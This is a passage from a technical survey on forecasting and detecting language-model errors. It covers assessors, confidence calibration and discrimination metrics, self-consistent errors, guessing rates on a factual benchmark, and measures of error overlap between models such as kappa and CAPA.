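Cui and colleagues also edited questions to fit an explanation and found that the measured difficulty moved in the expected direction, which is good evidence that the explanations describe real causes. An evaluator who searches many groups of questions will find some with high error rates by chance. If a model has a 10% error rate everywhere and an evaluator looks at 200 groups of 20 questions, about two will have an error rate of 30% or more. Testing a suspected weak spot on new questions is the simplest way to guard against these false alarms.

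### Whether missing knowledge makes questions fail together

Errors may cluster because the model lacks some piece of knowledge and fails every question that requires it. Ali (2026) tested this explanation in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* and found that other causes can easily produce similar clustering.

Ali began with single models, asking each the same questions up to 100 times. A model's knowledge doesn't change between runs, so if the model tends to get two questions right together in some runs and wrong together in others, the cause must be something the questions share within a run.

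Ali calculated the correlation between every pair of questions and then the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. A large eigenvalue means that the model tends to get a group of questions right or wrong together. With $q$ questions and $k$ runs, chance alone produces eigenvalues up to about $(1+\sqrt{q/k})^2$, or 5.36 for 173 questions and 100 runs.

In 12 experiments, each answer had its own random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, and no eigenvalue exceeded the limit. In three others, all the questions in a run shared either a seed or a set of worked examples in the prompt, and two to four eigenvalues exceeded it. Questions that share a seed get the same random numbers, so a draw that favours the letter B on one question can favour it on others too. In one of the experiments with shared examples, the model copied the letters of the example answers.

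Ali then compared 24 models on 500 MMLU questions. The strongest pattern in the results was overall skill. The next strongest grouped the questions by the letter of the correct answer. When Ali moved the answer options to different letters, this pattern followed the letter, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64, and hardly followed the question. The pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81% of the time and so appeared to know the questions whose answer was A.

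Ali next counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly in all four arrangements of the options. Only a marginal pattern that skill did not explain remained, and it was tied to two pairs of near-identical models and to Llama-3.2-1B.

These results don't contradict the clustering in System A. The tests on single models looked for questions whose results vary together from run to run, and a model can be bad at a topic without any such variation. The comparison between models adjusted for each question's general difficulty, so it could reveal only topics that some models fail and equally skilled ones pass, not topics that are hard for all of them.

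In simulations, Ali's method also usually failed to detect weaker patterns, such as a factor that affected only nine questions or a second skill half as strong as the first. The study shows that shared mistakes across questions are poor evidence of missing knowledge until the evaluator has ruled out seeds, prompts and letter preferences as causes. It does not establish how often missing knowledge is the cause.

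### Whether people can forecast errors

People usually decide what to ask a model by judging how hard the task looks. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examined how well this works with 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting data. The researchers rated each task's difficulty from 0 to 100, according to how often people expected an average person to fail.

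Models failed more often as this difficulty rose, so people could roughly predict where errors would occur. But almost no level was easy enough for models to be nearly error-free. The one clear exception was GPT-4's near-perfect record on easy and medium science questions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% right at the easiest level, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard tasks. Some models could add numbers of 50 digits or more but still failed at a prompt like "Add 3913 and 92".

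Having people check the models' answers afterwards did not make up for this, because they reliably caught wrong ones only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple.

These models are now old, and none of them used extended reasoning. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested newer models on 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam. It had a much better measure of human difficulty, because each problem came with the error rate of the hundreds of thousands of students who sat that year's exam.

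How hard a problem is for people weakly predicts whether models get it wrong, and it becomes less predictive as models improve. Human error rates explained 27% of the variation between problems in the models' average accuracy when the models answered almost immediately, and 18% when they reasoned at length. The points examiners assigned to each problem explained 15% and 5%, respectively. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro with extended reasoning, scored 99.4%, or about two errors in 339 problems.

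A model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether the problems students find hard are a good guide to its errors. Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 reached comparable scores with extended reasoning, but the reasoning mostly removed Sonnet 4.5's failures on the problems students found hardest and Sonnet 4's failures on easier ones. Extended reasoning also caused some new errors that a person would have had little reason to expect. Among 204 easier problems, there were 11 that Qwen3-VL-32B usually solved without extended reasoning and usually failed with it.

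### Programs that forecast errors

An assessor is a program that predicts how likely a model is to answer a question correctly, before the model answers it. Developers usually build one by running the model on many questions and training the assessor on the results. The operator can then send questions with a low predicted chance of success to a person or another model.

Researchers usually score assessors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the assessor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to a randomly chosen question it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

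Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) argued in *PredictaBoard* that evaluators should judge a model together with its assessor. For example, they think a driving system that misses pedestrians only at night is safer than one that fails less often but at random.

Their main measure is the predictably valid region, the share of questions an operator can let the model answer while keeping its error rate on them below a chosen limit. They tested 41 models with 12 simple assessors each, or 492 pairs, on MMLU-Pro. Most of the assessors did little better or worse than guessing, and only a few came near an AUROC of 0.7. With a 20% error limit, the best pairs could accept many questions. That share fell sharply at limits of 10% and 5% and was close to zero at stricter limits. The assessors did even worse on a different benchmark.

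*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) got better results by describing what each question demands. It defined 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and how unusual a question is. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, usually from 0 to 5. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One model with an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning solved 90.5% of the problems in GSM8K, which typically demand level 2, but only 13.3% of a set of olympiad problems with demands around 4 and 5.

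Their assessor used these ratings to predict the results of 15 models. Its average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Its predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

An earlier version of the paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), gives the figures for each model. On new benchmarks, the assessor scored 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, the most accurate model in the study. Another assessor, which used only the wording of the questions, did well on familiar tasks, but its score for GPT-4o fell to 0.40 on new benchmarks, which is worse than guessing. An assessor can therefore do well in testing and still mislead an operator whose users ask new kinds of questions.

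The two studies' results probably differ partly because of the questions they used. Even the assessor that used only wording averaged about 0.80 on familiar tasks in the later study, while similar ones were mostly near chance in PredictaBoard. The later study mixed very easy benchmarks with very hard ones. GPT-4o scored 98.9% on one about dates and 27.2% on one about chemistry, so an assessor could do quite well just by recognising which benchmark a question came from.

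The next table shows what such scores would mean in practice if a model answered 75% of questions correctly and an assessor's scores for right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC of the assessor | Questions accepted, at most 10% errors | Questions accepted, at most 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | none | none |
| 0.70 | 24% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 41% | 12% |
| 0.84 | 65% | 39% |

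An operator can let the model handle a large part of the work if the assessor scores 0.84, but at 0.70, an operator who wants at most 5% errors has to send nearly everything elsewhere.

Variable errors limit how well any assessor can predict failures from the question alone. Suppose a model fails 40% of the time on half of the questions and never fails on the rest. An assessor that knew these rates exactly would have an AUROC of only about 0.81, because the question doesn't determine which runs will fail.

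An assessor can also predict errors from the model's internal activity. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that simple classifiers could use this activity to predict success on mathematics and programming problems before the model had written a word. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) measured the activity after 48 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning. Where the model had not yet stated an answer, a classifier predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76. Measurements taken after reasoning has begun can reveal a mistake in a particular run, which the question alone can't show.

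The simplest way to foresee a model's errors is to ask the model. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate. The newer Claude models seemed to do so less, while the Llama and GPT models showed no trend. Such forecasts can still be useful, since a model that overestimates its chances on every task may still rank the tasks correctly.

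## When a model's confidence reveals its errors

A model's confidence in an answer can help an operator decide whether a person should check that answer. How much it helps depends on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. For example, a calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

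A model can be calibrated without its confidence distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gives 80% confidence every time, and gets 800 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the 200 errors. Someone who uses that confidence to choose 200 answers to check can expect to find about 40 errors, the same as if they chose at random. A weather forecaster who announced the yearly average chance of rain every morning would be calibrated in the same way.

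Now suppose another model is also right 800 times, but gives 50% confidence to every right answer and 40% to every wrong one. Its confidence is much too low on average, but anyone who notices the pattern can find every error by checking the answers marked 40%.

### Four ways to score confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, with average confidence $c_b$ and a share $a_b$ of right answers, then

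$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert a_b - c_b\rvert$$

A score of 0 is best. Wide bins can make a model look better than it is, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel inside a bin. Bins with few answers can make it look worse by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model that gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers will show an average gap of about three percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.

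The previous section used AUROC for assessors. It also measures discrimination here, with the model's confidence replacing the assessor's score. A right and a wrong answer with equal confidence count as half a correctly ordered pair. AUROC depends only on how the confidence figures are ordered, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged.

The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Rabanser and colleagues, who use ECE, AUROC and the Brier score to test AI agents, note that the Brier score rewards honesty. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model reports $c$, the expected score is

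$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

which is lowest when $c = p$. When all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, the Brier score splits into three parts, where $a$ is the model's overall accuracy:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(c_b-a_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(a_b-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{set by accuracy}}$$

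Resolution is high when answers at different confidence levels have very different chances of being right. It is zero for the model whose confidence is always 80%.

The risk–coverage curve is closest to what an operator needs. The evaluator keeps the most confident answers first and plots the error rate among the answers kept (the risk) against the share of questions kept (the coverage). For the model that always gives 80% confidence, the curve is a flat line at 20%. For a model whose confidence is informative, the error rate falls as the operator keeps fewer answers.

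The table below compares three hypothetical models, all with an accuracy of 80%. The model in the middle row is right on 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence and on 65% of those it gives with 65% confidence.

| Confidence the model gives | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Error rate on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 95% on half the answers, 65% on the rest | 0 | 0.138 | 0.73 | 5% |
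| 50% when right, 40% when wrong | 0.48 | 0.232 | 1.00 | 0% |

The last model has the worst Brier score, although its confidence reveals every error. An operator can fix the score by reading 50% as "right" and 40% as "wrong", which would bring it to zero. Relabelling can't help the model whose confidence is always 80%. Discrimination therefore matters more than calibration for catching errors, but calibration matters when someone needs the probability itself, for instance to decide whether a 5% risk of error is acceptable.

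### Calibration in each field

Good calibration on average can hide bad calibration in every subject. Suppose a model answers 500 questions about chemistry and 500 about law, and gives 90% confidence each time. It gets 99% of the chemistry questions right and 81% of the law questions:

| Field | Questions | Confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 500 | 90% | 495 (99%) | 9 points too low |
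| Law | 500 | 90% | 405 (81%) | 9 points too high |
| Both | 1,000 | 90% | 900 (90%) | none |

The overall ECE is zero, yet the model's confidence is nine points off in each field. A law firm that relied on the 90% figure would expect one wrong answer in ten and get nearly one in five. The zero also depends on the mix of questions. If nine questions in ten were about law, accuracy would be 82.8%, and the model would be about seven points overconfident overall. If System A from the first section always reported 95% confidence, it would be perfectly calibrated overall but 35 points overconfident in its weak topic, where it is right only 60% of the time.

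Correcting the model's confidence separately for each field also improves discrimination. If the model reported 99% for chemistry and 81% for law, its AUROC would rise from 0.50 to 0.75. An operator could then send the 500 answers with lower confidence to a person and catch 95 of the 100 errors.

Measurements on real models suggest that differences between subjects are large enough to matter. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, each model judged whether its own answer was true, and the probability it gave to "True" served as its confidence. For errors that varied when the model answered again, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.76 on science questions and between 0.80 and 0.85 on trivia. Qwen2.5-14B had the largest difference, with 0.67 on science and 0.85 on trivia. AUROC measures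 how well confidence separates correct answers from errors, but not how close the confidence was to the actual success rate in each subject.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports calibration on MMLU-Pro for all 14 disciplines combined. The models answered only 16–29% of the questions correctly, but their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. A model that is 60 points overconfident on average must be at least 60 points overconfident in some discipline. A small average gap doesn't show how large the gaps are in individual disciplines, because overconfidence in one may have cancelled underconfidence in another, as in the chemistry and law example. These models were weak, and much more accurate models have less room for overconfidence.

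### Multicalibration and its cost in data

Multicalibration is the demand that a model be calibrated within many groups of questions at once. It came out of research on fairness, where the groups are groups of people. For a list of groups and a tolerance $\alpha$, the requirement is

$$\bigl|\,P(\text{right} \mid \text{group } g,\ \text{confidence } v) - v\,\bigr| \le \alpha \quad\text{for every } g \text{ and } v$$

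The groups may overlap. A Spanish question about drug doses could belong to the groups for medicine, Spanish and numerical answers, and the model's confidence would have to be right on average in each of them.

A simple procedure can achieve this without retraining the model. A program searches for a group and a confidence level at which the gap is larger than $\alpha$, shifts the confidence there by the size of the gap, and searches again. Each shift lowers the Brier score by the share of answers affected times the squared gap. In the example above, raising the chemistry figure from 90% to 99% lowers the score by $0.5 \times 0.09^2$, or about 0.004, and correcting the law figure lowers it by the same amount. Since the Brier score can't go below zero, the program must eventually run out of gaps to correct.

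The program needs a lot of labelled data because it has to measure accuracy separately at each confidence level in each group. Measuring accuracy to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 200 answers where accuracy is near 95% and more than 1,000 where it is near 55%. Five confidence levels between 50% and 100% would take about 3,600 answers per group. Treating 14 disciplines as separate groups would take about 50,000 answers, four times the number of questions in MMLU-Pro. Even then, three or four of the 70 measurements would probably be off by more than three points by chance.

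Testing overlapping groups takes fewer answers than this suggests, because the same answer counts towards every group it belongs to. Rare groups take far more questions if an evaluator samples them at random from what users ask. For a group that makes up 1% of users' questions, the evaluator needs more than 350,000 to collect 3,600 from the group. Writing questions specifically for the group greatly reduces the number needed, provided the questions resemble what users really ask.

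Multicalibration corrects confidence only for the groups on the list. If nobody thought to include questions with double negatives, the model can be badly overconfident on them. Multicalibration also doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within a group. After the correction, every law answer in the example has the same confidence, 81%, so the operator can't tell which 95 of the 500 are wrong.

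### Where a confidence figure comes from

A language model has no single built-in measure of confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares four signals that researchers use instead.

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own words. As it writes, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as its confidence. This measure takes little extra compute, but it works less well for free text, where the model can word the same fact in many ways. A low probability for one wording may mean only that several other wordings were also likely.

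The next two measures of confidence come from what the model writes. Researchers can ask the model for a percentage, or they can ask it to hedge and then translate phrases such as "probably" into probabilities. The case for hedges is that people usually express doubt in words rather than numbers, so models learn from text that contains far more hedges than numerical probabilities.

The last signal is agreement among repeated samples. The operator puts the same question to the model many times and sees how often the answer stays the same. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) uses a version of this for medical questions, with 20 answers from most models. Its score is 1 minus the entropy of the answers, a measure of how widely they are spread, divided by the largest entropy possible:

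$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_a p_a \log p_a}{\log m}$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of runs that gave answer $a$, and $m$ is the number of possible outcomes, including no valid answer, so $m$ is 5 for a question with four options. If 15 of the 20 answers are A and five are B, the score is 0.65. If all 20 answers are the same, the score is 1 whether or not they are correct, so the paper describes it as a measure of stability.

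These signals can differ widely for the same answers. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, stated confidence was 25 to 60 points higher than confidence based on token probabilities, so the latter was closer to the models' actual accuracy. The worst cases were questions where the token probabilities were spread over several options but the model still stated high confidence. Rewording the request did not remove the overconfidence in any model.

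The prompt's wording does affect the confidence a model reports for individual answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) tested a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model on trivia questions. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 80% confidence. An operator who sent every answer below 80% to a person would have sent a different set with each prompt.

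Recent studies disagree about whether agreement among a model's samples is a better signal than its stated confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared signals in 30 experimental conditions on open models. Agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence and the best Brier score, but it took about ten times as much compute. The paper advises operators not to rely on stated confidence alone to route questions.

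In the trivia study, by contrast, agreement was the weakest signal for both models, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. This is probably partly because the study used only three extra samples per question, so agreement could take just four values and many right and wrong answers tied. The study also had very few errors, nine from DeepSeek and eight from Sonnet. Averaging different signals did not clearly improve the results for either model.

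A classifier can also produce a confidence score from the model's internal activity. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found that such classifiers gave useful signals, but for factual recall, a predictor given only the prompt did almost as well. The classifiers may therefore have detected mostly that a question was hard, and little about the particular answer.

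### Errors that a model repeats every time

Tan and colleagues tested what happens to confidence signals when a model repeats the same error instead of making different ones. They took the model's most probable answer, drew 15 more at random, and used a language program to test whether all 16 meant the same thing. If all 16 matched and the answer was wrong, the researchers called it a self-consistent error.

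They then tested how well four kinds of signal separated right answers from each kind of error. The ranges below cover four models and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia.

| Signal | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
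| Classifier on internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Agreement was the best of the three signals that needed no training when the model's wrong answers varied across samples, but it was no better than guessing when they were all the same. The second result follows almost entirely from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed completely, so a detector based on agreement was bound to score them as highly as possible. The other signals also did worse on these errors, which is more informative because the definition didn't require it. Even the trained classifier lost accuracy, and it lost more when the researchers trained it on science and tested it on trivia, or the other way round.

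On the science questions, the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly as models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family and from 1 to 70 billion in the Llama family. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer, so a larger share of the bigger models' errors were ones that repeated sampling can't reveal. Tan and colleagues suggest that widespread misconceptions in the training data could be a cause, but did not test this.

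These models date from 2024, but the 2026 trivia study found the same kind of error in newer ones. All three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. These errors included a false claim about a boxer and another about the origin of the ambulance. The samples differed in wording but repeated the misconception.

Self-consistent errors set a lower limit on the risk–coverage curve. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, 40 of these errors are self-consistent, and its samples agree completely on 800 of the 900 questions it gets right. If the operator keeps only answers with complete agreement, 840 remain, and 40 of them, or 4.8%, are wrong. The operator can't lower this rate by requiring more agreement, because the samples for these answers already agree completely. Tan and colleagues caught more of these errors by adding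 signals from a second model, which helps as long as the second model doesn't make the same errors.

### How often leading models guess

Whether a model answers at all can also show how confident it is. A model that refuses when it is unsure applies its own confidence threshold, so the user never sees the answers that fall below it.

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of this kind for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and says that no answer is better than a wrong one. Another language model marks each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

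The firm's "hallucination rate" is a guessing rate. If $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, $q$ the number of partly correct ones and $n$ the number of questions not attempted, it is

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{i}{i+q+n}$$

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. A guessing rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of its answers were wrong.

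Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy in October 2026, so scores on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are not comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports guessing rates on this version of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum effort setting, and the Google models ran at high.

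The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. We can use this and the guessing rate to calculate the share of all questions each model got wrong. Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, and half of its non-correct responses were wrong. If $r$ is its accuracy, then $r - 0.5(1-r) = 0.48$, so $r$ is about 65% and about 17% of all its responses were wrong.

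| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Refused or partly right | Wrong, out of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy was second only to that of Claude Fable 5.2. The older Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 68%, so GPT-6.2 Astra presumably scored at least that. With a guessing rate of 59%, it would then have been wrong on at most about 19% of all questions. Opus 5.5 may have given about the same number of wrong answers, even though its guessing rate was much lower.

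The guessing rate can rise even if a model gives no more wrong answers than before. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and 10% wrong, and refuses the other 30%. Its guessing rate is 25%. If the next version learns the answers to two thirds of the questions the model used to refuse, it will get 80% right and still 10% wrong, and its guessing rate will be 50%. The increase from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra could have happened this way, or the newer model could be guessing more. Of the Google models, Carbon did guess more than Argon. Its accuracy was ten points higher, but it also gave wrong answers to about 5% of all questions, compared with 2% for Argon.

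Each row of the table is one point on a risk–coverage curve. If partly correct answers are excluded, Carbon answered about 63% of the questions with an error rate of 7%, and Opus 5.5 answered about 83% with an error rate of 21%. Carbon may be better at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones, or it may decline to answer more readily. Opus 5.5 might do as well if it also withheld its 20% least confident answers. The published figures can't settle this because they don't include a confidence score for every answer, which an evaluator would need to draw the rest of each curve.

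How readily a model should refuse depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses $k$ points, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above $k/(1+k)$. The net score sets $k$ at 1, so answering raises it on average whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. On the figures above, Opus 5.5 scores higher than Carbon only if a wrong answer loses less than about 0.6 points.

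A model that refused every question would have a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models when Jackson and colleagues launched the test in 2025. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39% each. But GPT-5's guessing rate was 81%, so it got about 49% of all questions wrong, and Grok 4's was 64%, so it got about 39% wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, despite a lower accuracy of 36%. The best scores in the six fields went to models from three different companies, so an operator who works in one field should check the results for that field before choosing a model.

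## How the overlap between two sets of errors is measured

If a model's confidence doesn't reveal its errors, an operator can compare its answers with a second model's. Researchers measure the overlap between two models' errors in several ways, which can give very different figures for the same pair.

Suppose two language models, C and D, answer the same 1,000 four-option questions. C gets 200 wrong and D gets 300 wrong. There are 140 questions that both get wrong, and on 84 of those they choose the same wrong option.

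| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| **A wrong** | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| **Total** | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The joint error rate is 14%. With independent errors it would be $0.2 \times 0.3$, or 6%.

### Agreement beyond chance

The observed agreement is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, which here is $(640 + 140)/1000 = 0.78$. Accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives the example of two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time and so agree on 90.5% of items. If the errors of A and B were unrelated, their expected agreement would be $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$.

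Error consistency, the measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced, corrects for this. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, applied to right-or-wrong records:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}} = \frac{0.78 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} = 0.42$$

Models A and B have a kappa of 0.42, which means they achieve 42% of the agreement possible beyond chance. Independent errors would give a kappa of 0, and a kappa of 1 means the models miss exactly the same questions. Kappa is negative if they share fewer errors than chance would produce.

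Simulation gives nearly the same result. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with people on questions about images, simulated 100 responders for each model that were as accurate as the model but made their errors on random questions. The real disagreement could then be divided by the simulated disagreement. For A and B, this ratio would be about $0.22/0.38 = 0.58$, which is $1 - \kappa$.

The error correlation, or phi, is slightly higher:

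$$\rho = \frac{0.14 - 0.06}{\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}} = 0.44$$

Phi and kappa rescale the same covariance, which is 0.08 for A and B. They are equal when the two models have the same error rate; otherwise kappa is closer to zero. The difference is small for A and B but can be large. If one model misses 5% of the questions and another misses those and others, 40% in all, phi is 0.28 and kappa is 0.15.

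*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) explains kappa more concretely by supposing that one model copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some questions and answers the rest independently. If the two models are equally accurate, kappa is the share of questions copied. If their accuracies differ, the share also depends on which model copies. The table above would fit B copying A on 50% of the questions, or A copying B on 38%. Real models can reach such figures without copying, since they may have learned the same mistakes from similar data.

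### Whether the wrong answers match

The figures so far don't take into account whether A and B chose the same wrong option, as they did on 84 of their 140 shared errors. If they had chosen different wrong options on all 140, kappa would still be 0.42, but an operator who checks every disagreement would catch all 200 of A's errors. With the 84 matching answers, the operator catches 116, made up of 60 questions that B answers correctly and 56 on which B gives a different wrong answer.

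Kim and colleagues measured this with the agreement rate when both models are wrong. For A and B, that rate is 84/140, or 60%. If both picked at random among the three wrong options, it would be one third. On another benchmark they used, where most questions had ten options, the chance level was only 12.7%. An agreement rate of 40% would be barely above chance on a four-option test and about three times chance on that benchmark.

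Even one third is too low a baseline if models choose some wrong options more often than others. Suppose one wrong option on each question accounts for 70% of all wrong answers and the other two account for 15% each. Two models that chose independently at these rates would match on $0.7^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.15^2$, or 53.5%, of their shared errors. A and B's 60% would be only 6.5 percentage points above that baseline.

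The agreement rate also doesn't depend on how many questions both models miss. If A and B had only five missed questions in common, and chose the same wrong option on three of them, the rate would still be 60%. But the joint error rate would be 0.5% and kappa would be −0.29, so B would be an excellent check on A.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses a version of kappa that covers only the questions both systems get wrong. It calculates the chance level from how often each system gives each category as a wrong answer. This makes sense for images, where "dog" means the same thing in every picture, but not for multiple-choice questions, where the second option on one question has nothing to do with the second option on the next. With a chance level of one third, the same formula would give A and B a score of 0.40.

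A newer measure combines how often models fail together with how often their wrong answers match. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, start from the questions that at least one of the two models misses. A and B have 360 of these, and they give the same wrong answer on 84, or 23%. This is the product of two shares:

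$$\frac{84}{360} = \frac{140}{360} \times \frac{84}{140} \approx 0.39 \times 0.60$$

Tieman and Markou then subtract the overlap expected by chance. They estimate it from how often other models' wrong answers match on each question, rather than assuming that all wrong options are equally attractive. The corrected score for A and B would be 0.20 if other models' wrong answers matched a third of the time, and 0.17 if they matched 53.5% of the time. They also ask each model every question five times and compare two models across all 25 pairs of answers, so an error that a model makes occasionally counts for less than one it always makes.

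### What CAPA adds

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended error consistency in two ways and called the result chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA).

Their first addition is to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. A and B then agree on the 640 questions they both get right and the 84 with the same wrong answer, which makes 0.724. By chance, they would both be right on 56% of the questions and both wrong on 6%. A third of that 6% would be matching answers, so the expected agreement is $0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58$. Putting these into the kappa formula gives

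$$\frac{0.724 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = 0.34$$

This is CAPA with hard predictions, meaning it uses only the option each model chose. With only two options, two wrong answers always match, so the result equals error consistency.

A positive CAPA score doesn't show that models prefer the same wrong answers, because missing the same questions also raises it. Suppose A and B still both missed 140 questions but chose the same wrong answer on only a third of them, as they would if they picked wrong answers at random. CAPA would be 0.25, even though their agreement rate when both are wrong would be at chance level.

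Their second addition is to use the probabilities that each model gives to the options. For a question $x$ with options $o$, let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the two models' probabilities. The observed agreement is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all $N$ questions:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

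The expected agreement uses the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, in place of accuracy. If every question has $m$ options,

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions and two options. The first model gives the first option a probability of 90% on the first question and 80% on the second, and the second model gives it 70% and 60%. The first option is correct only on the first question. Both models choose it both times, so they make the same mistake on the second question and error consistency is 1. The observed agreement in probabilities is 0.61 and the expected agreement is about 0.51, so CAPA is 0.21.

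Goel and colleagues regard the score of 1 as an overestimate, because the two models' probabilities differ. But using probabilities can also lower the score of identical models. Two copies of a model that answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy have a CAPA of 0.94 if the model always gives 99% to its chosen answer. If it always gives 80%, their CAPA falls to 0.26, although the copies still choose the same answer every time. The lower score is reasonable if users see answers drawn at random from the model's probabilities, because the copies would then often differ. If the model always gives its most probable answer, hard predictions reflect shared errors better.

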